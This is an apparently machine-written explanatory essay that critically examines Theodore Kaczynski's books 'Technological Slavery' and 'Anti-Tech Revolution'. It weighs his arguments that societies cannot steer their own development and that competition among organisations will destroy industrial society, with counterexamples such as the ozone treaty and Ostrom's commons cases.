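# Kaczynski's "Technological Slavery" and "Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How"

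## What are the two books, and how did they come to be written?

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who became notorious as the Unabomber. In prison he wrote two books, *Technological Slavery* and *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How*, which argue that modern technology is leading humanity towards a disaster worse than the collapse of technological society, and that only such a collapse can prevent it. Both grew out of "Industrial Society and Its Future", an essay usually called the manifesto, which he forced into print in 1995 by making its publication a condition for ending his bombing campaign.

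Kaczynski entered Harvard at sixteen, earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1967 and taught at Berkeley for two years before resigning without explanation. In 1971 he moved to a cabin near Lincoln, Montana, without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted sixteen bombs, many of them aimed at people connected with universities, airlines and computing. They injured 23 people and killed three: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association. *The Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's 35,000-word manifesto in September 1995. His brother David recognised the writing and went to the FBI, which arrested him in April 1996. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998, received several consecutive life sentences, and died by suicide in prison in June 2023.

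### The argument of the manifesto

The manifesto opens by claiming that the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "have been a disaster for the human race". Kaczynski's argument starts from biology. Until about ten thousand years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering in small groups with simple tools, and he holds that human minds and bodies are still suited to that life. He gives most importance to the need for what he calls the power process, which means having goals, working towards them, and reaching at least some of them, usually with a degree of independence. He thinks finding food in the wild meets this need but modern life mostly doesn't, so people take up "surrogate activities", pursuits that mainly serve to give them something to strive for.

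He then defines freedom by the same need. A free person, alone or in a small group, controls the life-and-death matters of his own existence. By that standard, modern people have many choices but little freedom. In a letter of 12 October 2004, which Kaczynski reprinted in *Technological Slavery* (2022), he grants that they can choose any religion or film they like and fly to Timbuktu. But they cannot start a business without permits, and they have no say in whether there will be a war or a nuclear accident, because large organisations decide such things. He blames technology's dependence on large organisations rather than bad rulers. Cars, for instance, need petrol, which is affordable only if a large organisation refines it on a vast scale.

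Kaczynski argues that reform cannot help because the parts of the system depend on one another. His example in the letters is manipulative advertising. A serious ban would conflict with free speech law, deprive the news media of income and reduce consumption, so he thinks nobody will enact one. He concludes that the system must end, and soon, because a larger system will do more damage when it collapses.

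Kaczynski relied on the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness as evidence that the power process is a real need. Animals that repeatedly suffered pain they could not escape later stopped trying, even when escape was easy. Animals with earlier practice at overcoming obstacles gave up less readily. Kaczynski summarised the experiments from memory, without a copy of Seligman's book, and inescapable electric shocks are very different from office work. He also conceded that some people seem to need no autonomy at all, which he called "somewhat problematic". The problem is more serious than he allowed, because his case against industrial society rests on the need being universal.

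### From *The Road to Revolution* to *Technological Slavery*

The first book, *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010), is an anthology centred on the manifesto. In the foreword, Kaczynski regrets that it is "an unorganized collection of writings" rather than a systematic exposition, and that it omits some important ideas entirely. He says he hurried because a federal prosecutor had proposed confiscating all his papers and giving them to his victims, and because the Bureau of Prisons was considering rules that would let wardens cut off nearly all outside contact for prisoners it deemed terrorists. He refers to his "alleged 'victims'", although he had pleaded guilty nine years earlier.

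The book reached print largely through David Skrbina, an American philosopher who began corresponding with Kaczynski in 2003. Skrbina recalled in *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015) that they searched for an American publisher for two years without success. Editions Xenia, a small Swiss firm, then published the book in 2008 as *The Road to Revolution*, in French and in an English printing of 400 copies that Kaczynski found full of errors. Feral House, an American press, issued a corrected and enlarged edition in 2010 under the title *Technological Slavery*, which he did not like either. Fitch & Madison published a third edition in 2019 and a fourth in 2022, both as the first of two planned volumes, but the second volume had not appeared when Kaczynski died.

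The Feral House edition contains the manifesto, several essays, letters, an interview and an account of the court case. The later volume keeps the manifesto, the letters and the 2002 essay "The System's Neatest Trick", adds eight appendices, and expands the manifesto's notes from 36 to 63. "The System's Neatest Trick" argues that campaigners against racism and sexism think of themselves as rebels while promoting values that an efficient industrial society needs anyway. Kaczynski is hostile to the left throughout his writing. The manifesto opens with the psychology of "leftists", whom he accuses of feelings of inferiority, and the foreword calls the left technological society's first line of defence.

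### The letters to Skrbina

Kaczynski considered his letters to Skrbina second in importance only to the manifesto. The 2022 edition prints extracts from nine of them, written between January 2004 and July 2005, out of a correspondence of more than a hundred letters. The objections from Skrbina and an unnamed colleague of his appear only where Kaczynski quotes or paraphrases them.

The longest exchange concerns reform. Skrbina and his colleague argued that societies do repair the harm technology causes. A problem arises, people suffer from it, and eventually a compromise reduces the damage to a level most of them accept. They cited slavery, political oppression, sanitation, and air and water pollution. Kaczynski replied in November 2004 that slavery was thousands of years old and elected government had been known since ancient Athens, so neither case suggests that help arrives in time. When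 reform did come, he argued, it came with wars and revolts, and because industrial economies did better without slaves and under elected governments. He said sanitation improved because epidemics hurt the system as well as people. He added that rich countries had dealt with obvious pollution, such as smog and stinking rivers, while mercury, pesticides and greenhouse gases kept accumulating.

In March 2005 he followed this with seventeen reasons why reform must fail. One of the better reasons is that people adapt to conditions the previous generation found degrading, so discomfort is an unreliable warning. His "star exhibit" was nuclear weapons, which offer ordinary people no benefit and which governments had still not abolished after sixty years. That is a fair point, but he overstated it when he wrote that there had been almost no progress. The world's stockpile had fallen by more than half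 since the 1980s, even as more states acquired the bomb.

The replies rest on a general rule that reform works only where the interests of the system and of human beings coincide. Counterexamples are too easily explained away under this rule. In 2005 Kaczynski listed the thinning of the ozone layer as an unsolved problem, eighteen years after governments had agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible. He could answer that the system needs an ozone layer too, so the agreement fits his rule. But unless one can say what the system's interests are before seeing how a reform turns out, the rule will fit any outcome.

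Skrbina also asked about a partial retreat, proposing that people "seek optimum levels of technology and social order". Kaczynski answered in January 2005 that the choice resembles a light switch. Either the system continues and technology eventually swallows everything, or the system breaks down and technology settles at a level nobody has chosen. He had written the previous August that steelworking, water wheels and ploughing would survive any collapse because a small community can manage them, whereas a car is useless once the refineries stop. He does not rule out that an optimum might exist, but he denies that anyone could apply it. His answer depends on the premise that nobody can steer a society, which he returned to at much greater length in the second book.

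The colleague held that a step so extreme needed a case "virtually beyond doubt". Kaczynski replied that the Western democracies had not met that standard before fighting the Second World War, and that human extinction or the permanent loss of freedom would be worse than anything a collapse might bring. This reply compares how bad the outcomes would be, but not how likely they are. Less than three weeks later he told Skrbina that he thought a worldwide physical disaster in the next few decades was less likely than the computer scientist Bill Joy or the British astronomer Martin Rees did. He liked to cite both men as alarmed insiders. His conclusion rested mainly on dignity. He had written in November that things were already bad enough in that respect, and he admitted that this was a value judgement.

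### Primitive life without the Garden of Eden

Skrbina objected that Kaczynski was ready to throw away art, music and literature. Kaczynski answered that their loss would be a consequence of collapse, not its purpose. He added that most people in industrial society merely consume art, while among the Mbuti, hunter-gatherers of the Congo forest, everyone sings and dances. He had already named the nomadic hunting-and-gathering band as his social ideal, which put him close to the anarcho-primitivists, anarchists who trace domination to civilisation itself and take hunter-gatherers as their model.

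Kaczynski broke with the anarcho-primitivists because he thought they misrepresented primitive life and attracted the wrong people. Their writings, he told Skrbina in August 2004, portray primitive life as a "politically correct Garden of Eden" in which nobody worked more than three hours a day and men and women were equal. He called this nonsense, since hunter-gatherers often worked hard, women tended to be subordinate, and the Mbuti quarrelled and fought. The editions up to 2010 included a long essay on the subject, "The Truth About Primitive Life". He thought the movement had some very good ideas but had drawn in too many leftists and too many followers without self-control, and that its character had become "sometimes childish". He openly hoped that an accurate picture of primitive life, including male dominance, might put off the wrong recruits. He also did not expect a collapse to return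 people to living in hunting bands, since hungry people will plant crops wherever crops grow.

Kaczynski's own picture of hunter-gatherers is less romantic, but it is not rigorous. To show that they had less stress and depression, he quotes trappers, travellers and ethnographers who found them cheerful, and compares these impressions with clinical statistics for modern Americans, which measure something different. He acknowledges that the evidence is almost entirely anecdotal and reports exceptions, such as suicide among elderly Inuit and severe anxiety over ritual among the Ainu of Japan.

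### Whether to read him

Skrbina's introduction to the 2010 edition is the fullest defence of reading the book. Skrbina (2010), in *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, condenses Kaczynski's argument into five steps: human beings evolved in low-technology conditions; present society differs radically from those conditions and puts unprecedented stress on people and nature; the stress will grow until the technological system moulds people entirely to its needs; reform cannot prevent this; therefore the system must end. He declares the logic sound and invites readers to attack the premises, but the logic also has a gap. *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, a set of university course notes, questions whether a natural state is necessarily good, since evolution may have fitted people for a life that favoured reproduction without making them happy.

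Skrbina calls Kaczynski's criminal tactics deplorable and wants them kept firmly separate from his ideas. He argues that prisoners keep a right to speak, that prison staff read all of Kaczynski's mail, that Kaczynski earned nothing from the book, and that an argument is no weaker because its author is in prison. He complains that the press wrote about Kaczynski's mental state and upbringing to avoid discussing what he said.

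Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin took the other side in *The American Reader* in October 2013. As Skrbina quotes them, they found "torturous logic and naked personal resentment" behind the attacks, and little in the manifesto that two earlier critics of technology, Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, had not already said. In a reply that went unpublished until 2015, Skrbina answered that Kaczynski's treatment was different and more up to date. He also compared the three murders to an American helicopter attack in Afghanistan that had just killed five people, and asked why the murders still caused outrage when the helicopter attack caused almost none.

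That comparison may show that the public is inconsistent, but it doesn't excuse the murders. The reply also undermines the separation that the introduction asked for, because Skrbina credits the killings with "forcing the problem of technology into the public eye" and says that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won". If Kaczynski has an audience because of the bombs, people can refuse to join it so as not to reward murder. This is not a fallacy, because they are objecting to the publicity and leaving open whether his argument is true. The introduction also says that hikers and the Forest Service pressed in on the cabin until Kaczynski "began to defend himself", which is a strange description of bombs that killed strangers in California and New Jersey.

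### The plan of *Anti-Tech Revolution*

*Anti-Tech Revolution*, published in 2016 (second edition 2020), comes much closer to the orderly treatment that Kaczynski had wanted the first book to be. It has four chapters and appendices. In the first two chapters, which cover the "why" of the subtitle, Kaczynski argues that no society can control its own development and that competition among organisations will lead the technological system to destroy itself, an idea he had sketched for Skrbina in October 2004. The last two cover the "how", drawing lessons from past movements and proposing a strategy for a new one. According to a note in the 2022 edition of *Technological Slavery*, the later book represents his view wherever the letters conflict with it.

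Little of the book was new to anyone who had followed Kaczynski's papers. John Jacobi, who reviewed it from a faulty advance scan, had already read nearly all of it as separate essays in the Labadie Collection, the University of Michigan's archive of radical literature. The main exceptions were the strategic guidelines and some of the appendices.

In the preface to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski concedes that he had to use many doubtful sources, including press reports and encyclopaedia articles, and he later extended the warning to the revised *Technological Slavery*. This was largely because he was in prison. He had no good library and depended on outside helpers, above all a researcher named Susan Gale, to find material and type his drafts. Other supporters bought him books with their own money. In the letters, he takes his account of modern propaganda from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*,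 and he says that he can cite no source on acid rain and contaminated fish and is relying on memory.

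## Why does Kaczynski think that no society can steer its own development?

Kaczynski (2020) states the thesis of the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* in its title, "The Development of a Society Can Never Be Subject to Rational Human Control". He denies that anyone can choose where a society should be in the long run and then get it there, though he grants that economists can foresee some immediate effects of a change in interest rates, and that governments can use this knowledge to influence inflation and unemployment. He argues by describing an obstacle to long-run control, supposing that somebody has overcome it, and then raising the next one.

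A lot depends on whether he is right, because without this premise his case against reform loses most of its force.

### The historical cases

The chapter opens with reforms that went wrong. In the sixth century BC the Athenian statesman Solon abolished a condition close to serfdom while leaving the aristocrats most of their wealth. This left Athens short of labour, so the Athenians bought or captured slaves from elsewhere and turned the city into a slave society. In 1919 the United States banned alcohol. Prohibition cut drinking per head by sixty or seventy percent, but it also enriched organised crime and corrupted officials, and the country repealed it in 1933. In 1953 President Eisenhower announced "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Iran was among the countries that received American technology, and by the 2000s veterans of the Cold War were warning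 that the spread of nuclear weapons might soon be unstoppable. Kaczynski calls the programme a fiasco and takes it as a sign that people have become worse at guiding their societies since Solon.

Kaczynski never explains how he picked these cases, and he seems to have picked them to fit his argument. Almost nobody could meet his standard of success, either. If a reform misses its immediate goal, he counts it as a failure. If it reaches the goal, he looks further ahead for something the reformer would have disliked. Bismarck unified Germany, industrialised it and held off democracy, and his political structure lasted until 1918. Kaczynski still counts him as a failure, partly because the First World War and Hitler would have horrified Bismarck. Kaczynski also doesn't ask what would have happened otherwise. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear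 weapons in the 1970s, and some sixty years later about nine have them. This is hardly a triumph, but "fiasco" is too strong a word without some idea of the alternative.

Kaczynski is more careful in the endnotes than in the text. In one, he reports an academic's opinion that Prohibition was unique in how widely people loathed it, which would make it a poor sample of reform in general. In another, he says that his rule has at least three kinds of exception and cites his October 2004 letter to Skrbina, where he wrote that intelligent administration can prolong an existing social order, that people can sometimes bring one down or hasten its fall, and that they can extend one over new territory. He says these exceptions have little relevance to the chapter, although the second is obviously convenient for him, since he wants a revolution.

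Kaczynski's cases show that large reforms often have consequences nobody intended, which few people would dispute. To show that no society can ever steer its own development, he needs the theoretical argument that follows.

### Why prediction fails

Kaczynski reasons that to control a society, you would have to know how it would react to whatever you did. He cites an estimate from the literature on economic planning that calculating rational prices for the United States alone would mean handling sixty trillion simultaneous equations. These would leave out psychology, politics and everything else that interacts with the economy. He adds that even with enough computing power, nobody could collect the data.

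The data would also have to be impossibly precise, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they swamp the forecast. Kaczynski takes a simple example from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Choose a starting number x(0) between 0 and 1 and a constant A between 0 and 4, and produce each new number from the last by the rule

x(n+1) = A · x(n) · (1 − x(n)).

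With A = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the first step gives 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.888, and the second gives 3.7 × 0.888 × 0.112, or about 0.368. Suppose the true starting value was 0.4001, so the measurement was off by one part in four thousand.

| Step | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.4001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.538 |
| 15 | 0.721 | 0.745 |
| 18 | 0.771 | 0.648 |
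| 20 | 0.837 | 0.489 |

The forecast is good for ten steps. At step 18 the gap passes 0.1 for the first time, and by step 20 the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value more precisely extends the forecast surprisingly little. If the true start is 0.40001, an error ten times smaller, the gap passes 0.1 at step 25, and if it is 0.400001, at step 35. The first extra decimal place therefore adds seven steps and the next adds ten, and the long-run average for this value of A is between six and seven steps per decimal place. In Kaczynski's terms, predicting the nth number requires an error in x(0) no larger than 10 to the power −kn, where k is a constant. Here k is about 0.15, so a forecast a hundred steps ahead needs fifteen or sixteen decimal places. Since quantum physics limits how precise any measurement can be, he concludes that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can ever predict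 a chaotic physical system.

Kaczynski claims only that a modern society almost certainly has some chaotic parts that can affect the whole, not that all of it is chaotic. That seems reasonable. But his example also shows that someone who could adjust A could control the sequence without being able to predict its twentieth number. With A = 3.7, the sequence soon settles into the range between about 0.26 and 0.93 and stays there, whatever the starting value. If A is lowered to 2.5, the sequence settles at 0.6, again from any start. Whether laws and institutions ever work like A is an open question that chaos theory alone doesn't settle.

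Kaczynski next argues that a future computer able to solve all the equations for our society would belong to a society much harder to predict, because more powerful computers make the society that contains them more complex. A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes, sometimes making the forecast false. This is a good argument that a society can't predict itself completely, but it matters less for partial predictions. We can work out that a tax on petrol will reduce driving without modelling every computer on Earth.

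### Steering without a forecast

Kaczynski raises the objection that steering doesn't require a long-range forecast. No one can predict where a car with no driver will end up if it rolls down a rough hillside. But a driver can avoid the worst bumps even if he knows only roughly how far the car will swerve when he turns the wheel, because he can correct each error with another turn. Perhaps a society could likewise intervene often and fix its mistakes as it goes.

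Kaczynski argues that too many people are trying to steer society in conflicting directions. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1890 that each person's will conflicts with everyone else's, and that the outcome is "something that no one wanted". Even when nearly everyone agrees, they can face the problem of the commons, in which everyone gains if all act in a certain way but each person gains by acting otherwise. For example, everyone benefits when everyone pays tax, but hardly anyone pays voluntarily.

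Kaczynski acknowledges that governments exist partly to solve this problem, by making people pay and letting a few leaders decide for everyone. But he doubts that more than about half a dozen leaders can agree well enough to govern consistently, and he argues that leaders have much less power than they seem to. A jail administrator in Sacramento told him that staff would paralyse the jail if their chief did too many things they resented. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the US Navy was like punching a feather bed. The Chinese emperor Shenzong, whose word was law, gave the reformer Wang Anshi a free hand in 1069, but people whose interests suffered fought the reforms bitterly, and few of the reforms survived the decade after the emperor's death. Dictators have the same problem. Stalin purged his officers, which crippled his army shortly before the German invasion. Hitler kept most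 of his officers, and some of them repeatedly tried to kill him.

Economic forces also limit what leaders can choose. Textile manufacturers in Massachusetts treated their workers well in the 1830s, but in the 1840s competition pushed wages down and hours up, whatever the owners might have preferred. General Franco's attempt to make Spain self-sufficient had brought the country close to economic collapse by the late 1950s. Kaczynski admits that much of this history is beyond his understanding, and that Franco may not have freely chosen the policy, but he concludes that a dictator cannot command an economy as a general commands an army.

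All this shows that leaders have limited power, but not that they have too little to steer a society. Kaczynski counts leaders' mistakes but gives them no credit for correcting them, and some of these cases look very much like leaders correcting a mistake. The United States gave up Prohibition after fourteen years, and Spain abandoned economic self-sufficiency in 1959 and then grew quickly.

Kaczynski would have a stronger point if he argued about timing. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) describes a milder form of the problem, in which people know too little about the harm a technology will do while it is young enough to control. Once it is widespread, changing it is expensive and the status quo has an unfair advantage. On this view, societies can still steer technology, but they tend to do so late and at great expense.

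Kaczynski quotes the sociologist Norbert Elias several times on the unplanned course of European history, but Elias also thought that people would be better able to intervene in such unplanned processes as they came to understand them. In a note, Kaczynski quotes Elias saying this and dismisses it as speculation left over from an age that believed in progress. He may be right that Elias had no evidence, but his own claim that no society will ever steer its development is also speculation about the future.

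### The philosopher-king

Kaczynski mentions one more obstacle, competition among organisations that seek power regardless of what a government wants, but leaves the discussion of it for his second chapter. He then makes his largest concession by imagining a philosopher-king, an all-powerful and well-meaning ruler who has somehow overcome every difficulty discussed so far.

Somebody would still have to choose this ruler, and it would not be the readers who like the idea of a philosopher-king. In a society whose members want different things, Kaczynski expects the job to go either to a bland compromise candidate who is afraid of offending anyone, or to the ruthless leader of a faction. That leader might be a Hitler, who wants power for himself, or a Lenin, who sincerely believes in his cause.

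The ruler would also die. Unless each successor had virtually identical values, each would steer in a slightly different direction, and over the centuries the society would wander at random. The Roman Empire could not even ensure a supply of competent emperors, let alone like-minded ones. Kaczynski concedes that he has no mathematical proof, but he thinks rational guidance requires assumptions so improbable that we can ignore the possibility.

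This is a good argument against putting hope in a benevolent dictator. But it is too strict a test of whether societies can steer their development, because by this stage of the argument steering means holding to one permanent set of values. A society that revised its goals as it learned more would fail this test, even though most people would think it was steering well.

### Putting a machine in charge

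Kaczynski expected the "techies" to reply that beings far more intelligent than us will solve these problems. "Techies" is his label for writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, who foresee a technological utopia within decades. He answers in Appendix One that, with one exception, the chapter's arguments don't depend on human stupidity or any other human weakness. He argues that a society of machines or human-machine hybrids would still contain conflicting aims, however clever its members, and would be more complex than ours.

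Kaczynski argues that control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep a spacecraft or an oil refinery on course, couldn't steer a society because it requires a precise model of whatever is being controlled. For a society, that model would have to cover the individual behaviour of every politician, general and executive whose decisions matter. Statistics may be enough for a marketing study, which doesn't need to know which individuals will buy the product, but they don't help when one person's decision can change a society's course. Someone would also have to choose the course and get everyone else to accept it.

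The exception concerns the ruler's values. Biotechnology might keep a philosopher-king alive indefinitely and so solve the problem of succession, but he would change with the society around him, and his policies would drift. A supercomputer "hardwired" with a fixed set of values would avoid this drift, and Kaczynski is willing to assume that someone could build one and that it would stay stable. But he asks who would choose its values and how they would give it absolute power, the same problem he raises about a philosopher-king.

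He also argues that no set of values would work. Values precise enough to settle every case would sometimes force the machine to make decisions that practically everyone found unreasonable. The machine could avoid this if its values were vague enough, but it would then have to use its own judgement, and hardwiring would no longer provide the stability that justified it. His evidence is that American courts rely on loose "balancing tests" in constitutional law because no rigid rules give acceptable results in all cases, and that two judges who apply the same test to the same facts often reach opposite conclusions.

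At least one AI developer has described this trade-off in similar terms. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles because it wanted the models to understand the reasons behind the behaviour it asked for. The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, which can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic accepts that this gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and thinks firm rules make the most sense where errors would do serious harm or where flexibility would invite manipulation. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany also finds that the constitution combines broad principles with ranked priorities and hard constraints.

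Kaczynski overlooks this kind of mixture. He writes as if a system of values had to be entirely rigid or entirely loose, when even the courts he cites combine settled rules with balancing tests. The mixture doesn't remove his worry, since the loose part can still drift and a trained model may not follow a document's instructions. It also doesn't answer his question about who picks the values. In this case a company picked them, and writing values for an assistant is much easier than writing them for a ruler.

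He had already attacked the idea of guiding AI at the end of Chapter One, where he criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make sure artificial intelligence would be "friendly" to humans. Kaczynski replied that rival groups would shape technology in their struggle for advantage, and that hopes of friendly AI served as propaganda to forestall public resistance. He relied on press reports and did not discuss the institute's research. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later grew so pessimistic that it called for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its main worry was that nobody knew how to build a safe machine. Kaczynski's objection would apply even if somebody did, because competitors could gain an advantage by omitting the safety measures.

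### Where steering has worked

Kaczynski expected critics to complain that he was proving at length what everyone already knows. He answered that intelligent people still propose grand schemes. In 2011, for example, the writer Naomi Klein called for worldwide planning to deal with global warming, unemployment and corporate power together. Such schemes, he wrote, "never, never, never are carried out successfully". Jacobi, a former associate of his, thought this chapter by far the best in the book and found its argument irrefutable, if sometimes "a little hyperbolic". But the hyperbole is a serious problem, because most people who want to control technology aim for something narrower than redesigning society, and the failure of total planning doesn't show that narrower efforts must fail.

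Kaczynski himself supplies the clearest counterexample, the international phase-out of the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. He had still listed the ozone layer as an unsolved problem in 2005, but Chapter Two of "Anti-Tech Revolution" calls the phase-out "a clear success". Governments recognised the danger, agreed on a remedy and carried it out, even though this was a worldwide problem of the commons, in which each country could have gained by leaving the sacrifice to others. Kaczynski replies that the agreement was possible only because these chemicals were of minor economic importance and had substitutes, whereas fossil fuels are central to every industrial economy.

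The contrast with fossil fuels is fair, but the substitutes for CFCs were not ready to use. American manufacturers had largely dropped their research on them in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation looked likely. Some of the substitutes then turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, the sort of surprise Kaczynski would predict. In 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well, correcting course as the driver on the hillside was supposed to do.

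The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected smaller cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed over the winter, and the villagers kept the pasture in good condition for centuries. Farmers around Valencia have shared scarce irrigation water for even longer, with their own officials and court. Ostrom found that such arrangements tend to last when the users help make the rules, watch one another, and punish a first offence lightly. Kaczynski's chapter does not mention her, but his reply about ozone would easily apply to her cases, since they involved at most about 15,000 people and no great power depended on them. They show only that a community can overcome a problem of the commons, which leaves open whether the whole world could.

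His reply is less convincing for war, where power is at stake. In the letter of October 2004, Kaczynski accepted that the human will to avoid war had made it unacceptable between the countries of Western Europe. He added that, over a longer period, this was just another case of small political units combining into larger and militarily stronger ones. Both descriptions may be true, but the first is still an example of people deliberately changing something that had shaped their continent for centuries. He even thought it conceivable that human will might one day eliminate war, which is hard to reconcile with the "never" in the chapter's title.

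## Will competition among organisations destroy technological society, and what would become of people?

In Chapter Two of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, "Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself", Kaczynski argues that competition among organisations will wreck the technological system and devastate life on Earth. He had put off discussing this competition in Chapter One, where he covered other obstacles to steering a society.

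Kaczynski's basic unit is the self-propagating system, anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing or by producing new systems like itself. Examples include organisms, beehives, nations, companies, churches, political parties and subcultures. The members needn't intend to propagate the group, just as bees don't intend to propagate their hive. When one system is a working part of another, he calls the part a subsystem and the whole its supersystem. A band of hunter-gatherers, for example, is a subsystem of its tribe.

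Kaczynski holds that natural selection works on organisations as well as organisms, because those best suited to survive and spread tend to displace the rest. He concedes that this principle is a tautology, useful only for drawing attention to things we might otherwise overlook. He also distances himself from the Social Darwinists, who took success in business as proof of moral superiority.

### The seven propositions and the forest kingdoms

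Kaczynski then puts forward seven propositions, which he finds plausible but says he cannot prove:

1. Wherever an environment is rich enough, self-propagating systems arise, and natural selection gives them increasingly subtle and complex ways to survive and spread.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue their immediate advantage with little or no regard for the long run.
3. Self-propagating subsystems come to depend on their supersystem and on the particular conditions inside it.
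4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
5. For human groups, this is the only consistent limit on area, so some groups will expand until they come close to it.
6. Now that travel is fast and communication almost instant, selection produces some groups that span the globe, and it would still do so if machines replaced people.
7. Where distance is no longer an effective limit, most power ends up with a relatively small number of global systems.

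Kaczynski explains Proposition 2 with a story about small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land grows more food, supports more people and raises a bigger army. To use invented numbers, since Kaczynski gives none, suppose that two kingdoms are the same size, that each tenth of their land feeds 10,000 people once cleared, and that one person in twenty can fight. A prudent kingdom clears four tenths and has 2,000 soldiers, while a reckless one clears eight tenths and has 4,000. If heavily cleared land loses its soil after sixty years, the prudent kingdom would be better off by then, but its reckless neighbour attacks in year ten with twice as many soldiers. Reckless kingdoms take over the region, and they all collapse when the soil is gone.

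The prudent king may foresee all of this and still lose. Kaczynski thinks the same is true of capitalists, who are greedy because competition eliminates those who give up present profit for the sake of the future. His example, in an appendix, is the risky mortgages that American lenders sold before the 2007 financial crisis. He asks readers to imagine that many small lenders could not have survived without selling them, but he names none. He admits that Fannie Mae, the giant government-sponsored mortgage company, could safely have avoided these mortgages, although it feared being left behind. This is a problem for his theory, which is about the most powerful organisations, because they may be the ones best able to survive being careful. He acknowledges that "clean" historical examples are scarce, and suggests only that competition of this kind probably contributed to the collapse of the Classic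 Maya.

Proposition 3 follows from the same reasoning. An organisation that spends resources preparing for the breakdown of its supersystem loses ground to one that spends everything on present opportunities. Trade, for instance, makes countries richer but leaves them vulnerable if that trade is cut off. By the end of the First World War, the British blockade had brought Germany to the verge of starvation, and Kaczynski thinks German submarines would have starved Britain into submission in either world war if Britain and America had not defeated them.

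### From competition to collapse

Together, the propositions describe a world in which a few global powers use modern technology to compete for immediate advantage. These powers all depend on conditions that have stayed within certain limits, such as a tolerable climate and a working world economy. Kaczynski thinks their competition will push those conditions so far outside the limits that no large organisation, and perhaps no complex organism, can survive.

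He reaches the same conclusion from the study of industrial accidents. A system is most likely to fail catastrophically when it is highly complex, so that small disturbances have unpredictable effects, and tightly coupled, so that a breakdown in one part quickly spreads to others. The world has long been complex, but fast transport and communication have made it tightly coupled too. When one forest region collapsed, people elsewhere carried on, whereas a failure today can spread to the whole world.

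Kaczynski expects the damage to be worse than in earlier mass extinctions. Those had one or a few blind causes, such as an asteroid, whereas organisations actively search for new things to exploit. He notes that miners moved on to poorer ores and drillers reached once-inaccessible oil. He thinks even solar power would do great harm, because the technological system expands until it has used all the available energy and then needs more. He therefore expects solar panels to eventually cover the habitats of wild plants and animals. His claim about energy is too sweeping, since American energy use was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2000, although the economy had grown by more than half. But world energy use rose by more than half over the same period, and his argument concerns the world as a whole.

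Living things also maintain the atmosphere, so he fears that destroying enough of them could make the air unfit for complex life. He says the Earth could plausibly end up like Venus, where the surface temperature is about 500°C. In *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson judged that adding carbon dioxide probably could not cause this, even in principle.

Kaczynski is more cautious about some of these claims than others. He opens the chapter by saying that he is going "out on a limb" and that rational people may disagree with him. He calls the prediction of a dead planet his personal opinion, unproved but plausible. But he considers it nearly certain that, if the technological system continues to develop, the biosphere will suffer about as badly as it did when the dinosaurs died out, the system will die, and few people, if any, will survive. This near certainty is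 hard to justify, because it depends on the propositions that he says he cannot prove.

### Why a world power or a treaty would not help

Destructive competition might end if one power defeated all the others, or if the leading powers agreed to stop it. Kaczynski doubts that they could make or enforce such an agreement, since they have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. He also gives three reasons why, even if they succeeded, the peace would not last.

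The world would still be complex and tightly coupled. Engineers can put barriers inside a chemical plant to stop a fault from spreading, but doing the same for the whole world would take a detailed plan for its political and economic development. Kaczynski thinks he has ruled out such a plan in Chapter One.

The victors would also turn on one another. Factions inside a great power restrain their quarrels while they face a common enemy, and he expects the quarrels to resume once the enemy is gone. He cites the Roman Republic after its major wars ended around 130 BC, Mexico after it repelled a Spanish landing in about 1829, and the American states after independence in 1783. The American example fits only partly, because the states did quarrel but adopted a stronger constitution within a few years, though civil war broke out in 1861.

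Finally, Proposition 1 implies that new competitors would keep appearing and evolve ways to escape notice or suppression. Kaczynski's examples include drug cartels, hackers and terrorists, but he thinks legal organisations matter more. Corporations have come to rival states, bureaucracies serve their own interests, and armies take over the governments that created them.

Japan's history is a test of both the forest story and the prediction that victors will turn on each other. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, warlords and then the builders of castles and cities stripped much of the country's accessible forest. By 1615 the Tokugawa shoguns had ended the civil wars. The historian Conrad Totman describes in *The Green Archipelago* (1989) how rulers and villagers later restricted logging and planted trees, and how the forests recovered. The country's more than two hundred domains kept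 the peace until the 1860s, although for most of that time no foreign power seriously threatened them. Kaczynski could reply that Japan was not a modern industrial society and that the shogunate did eventually fall. Still, the peace among these former rivals lasted two and a half centuries.

### Is selection strong enough?

Kaczynski anticipates the objection that a world society could perhaps be as well organised as an animal's body. The body's cells are also self-propagating systems, yet they cooperate without any external threat, except when the animal gets cancer.

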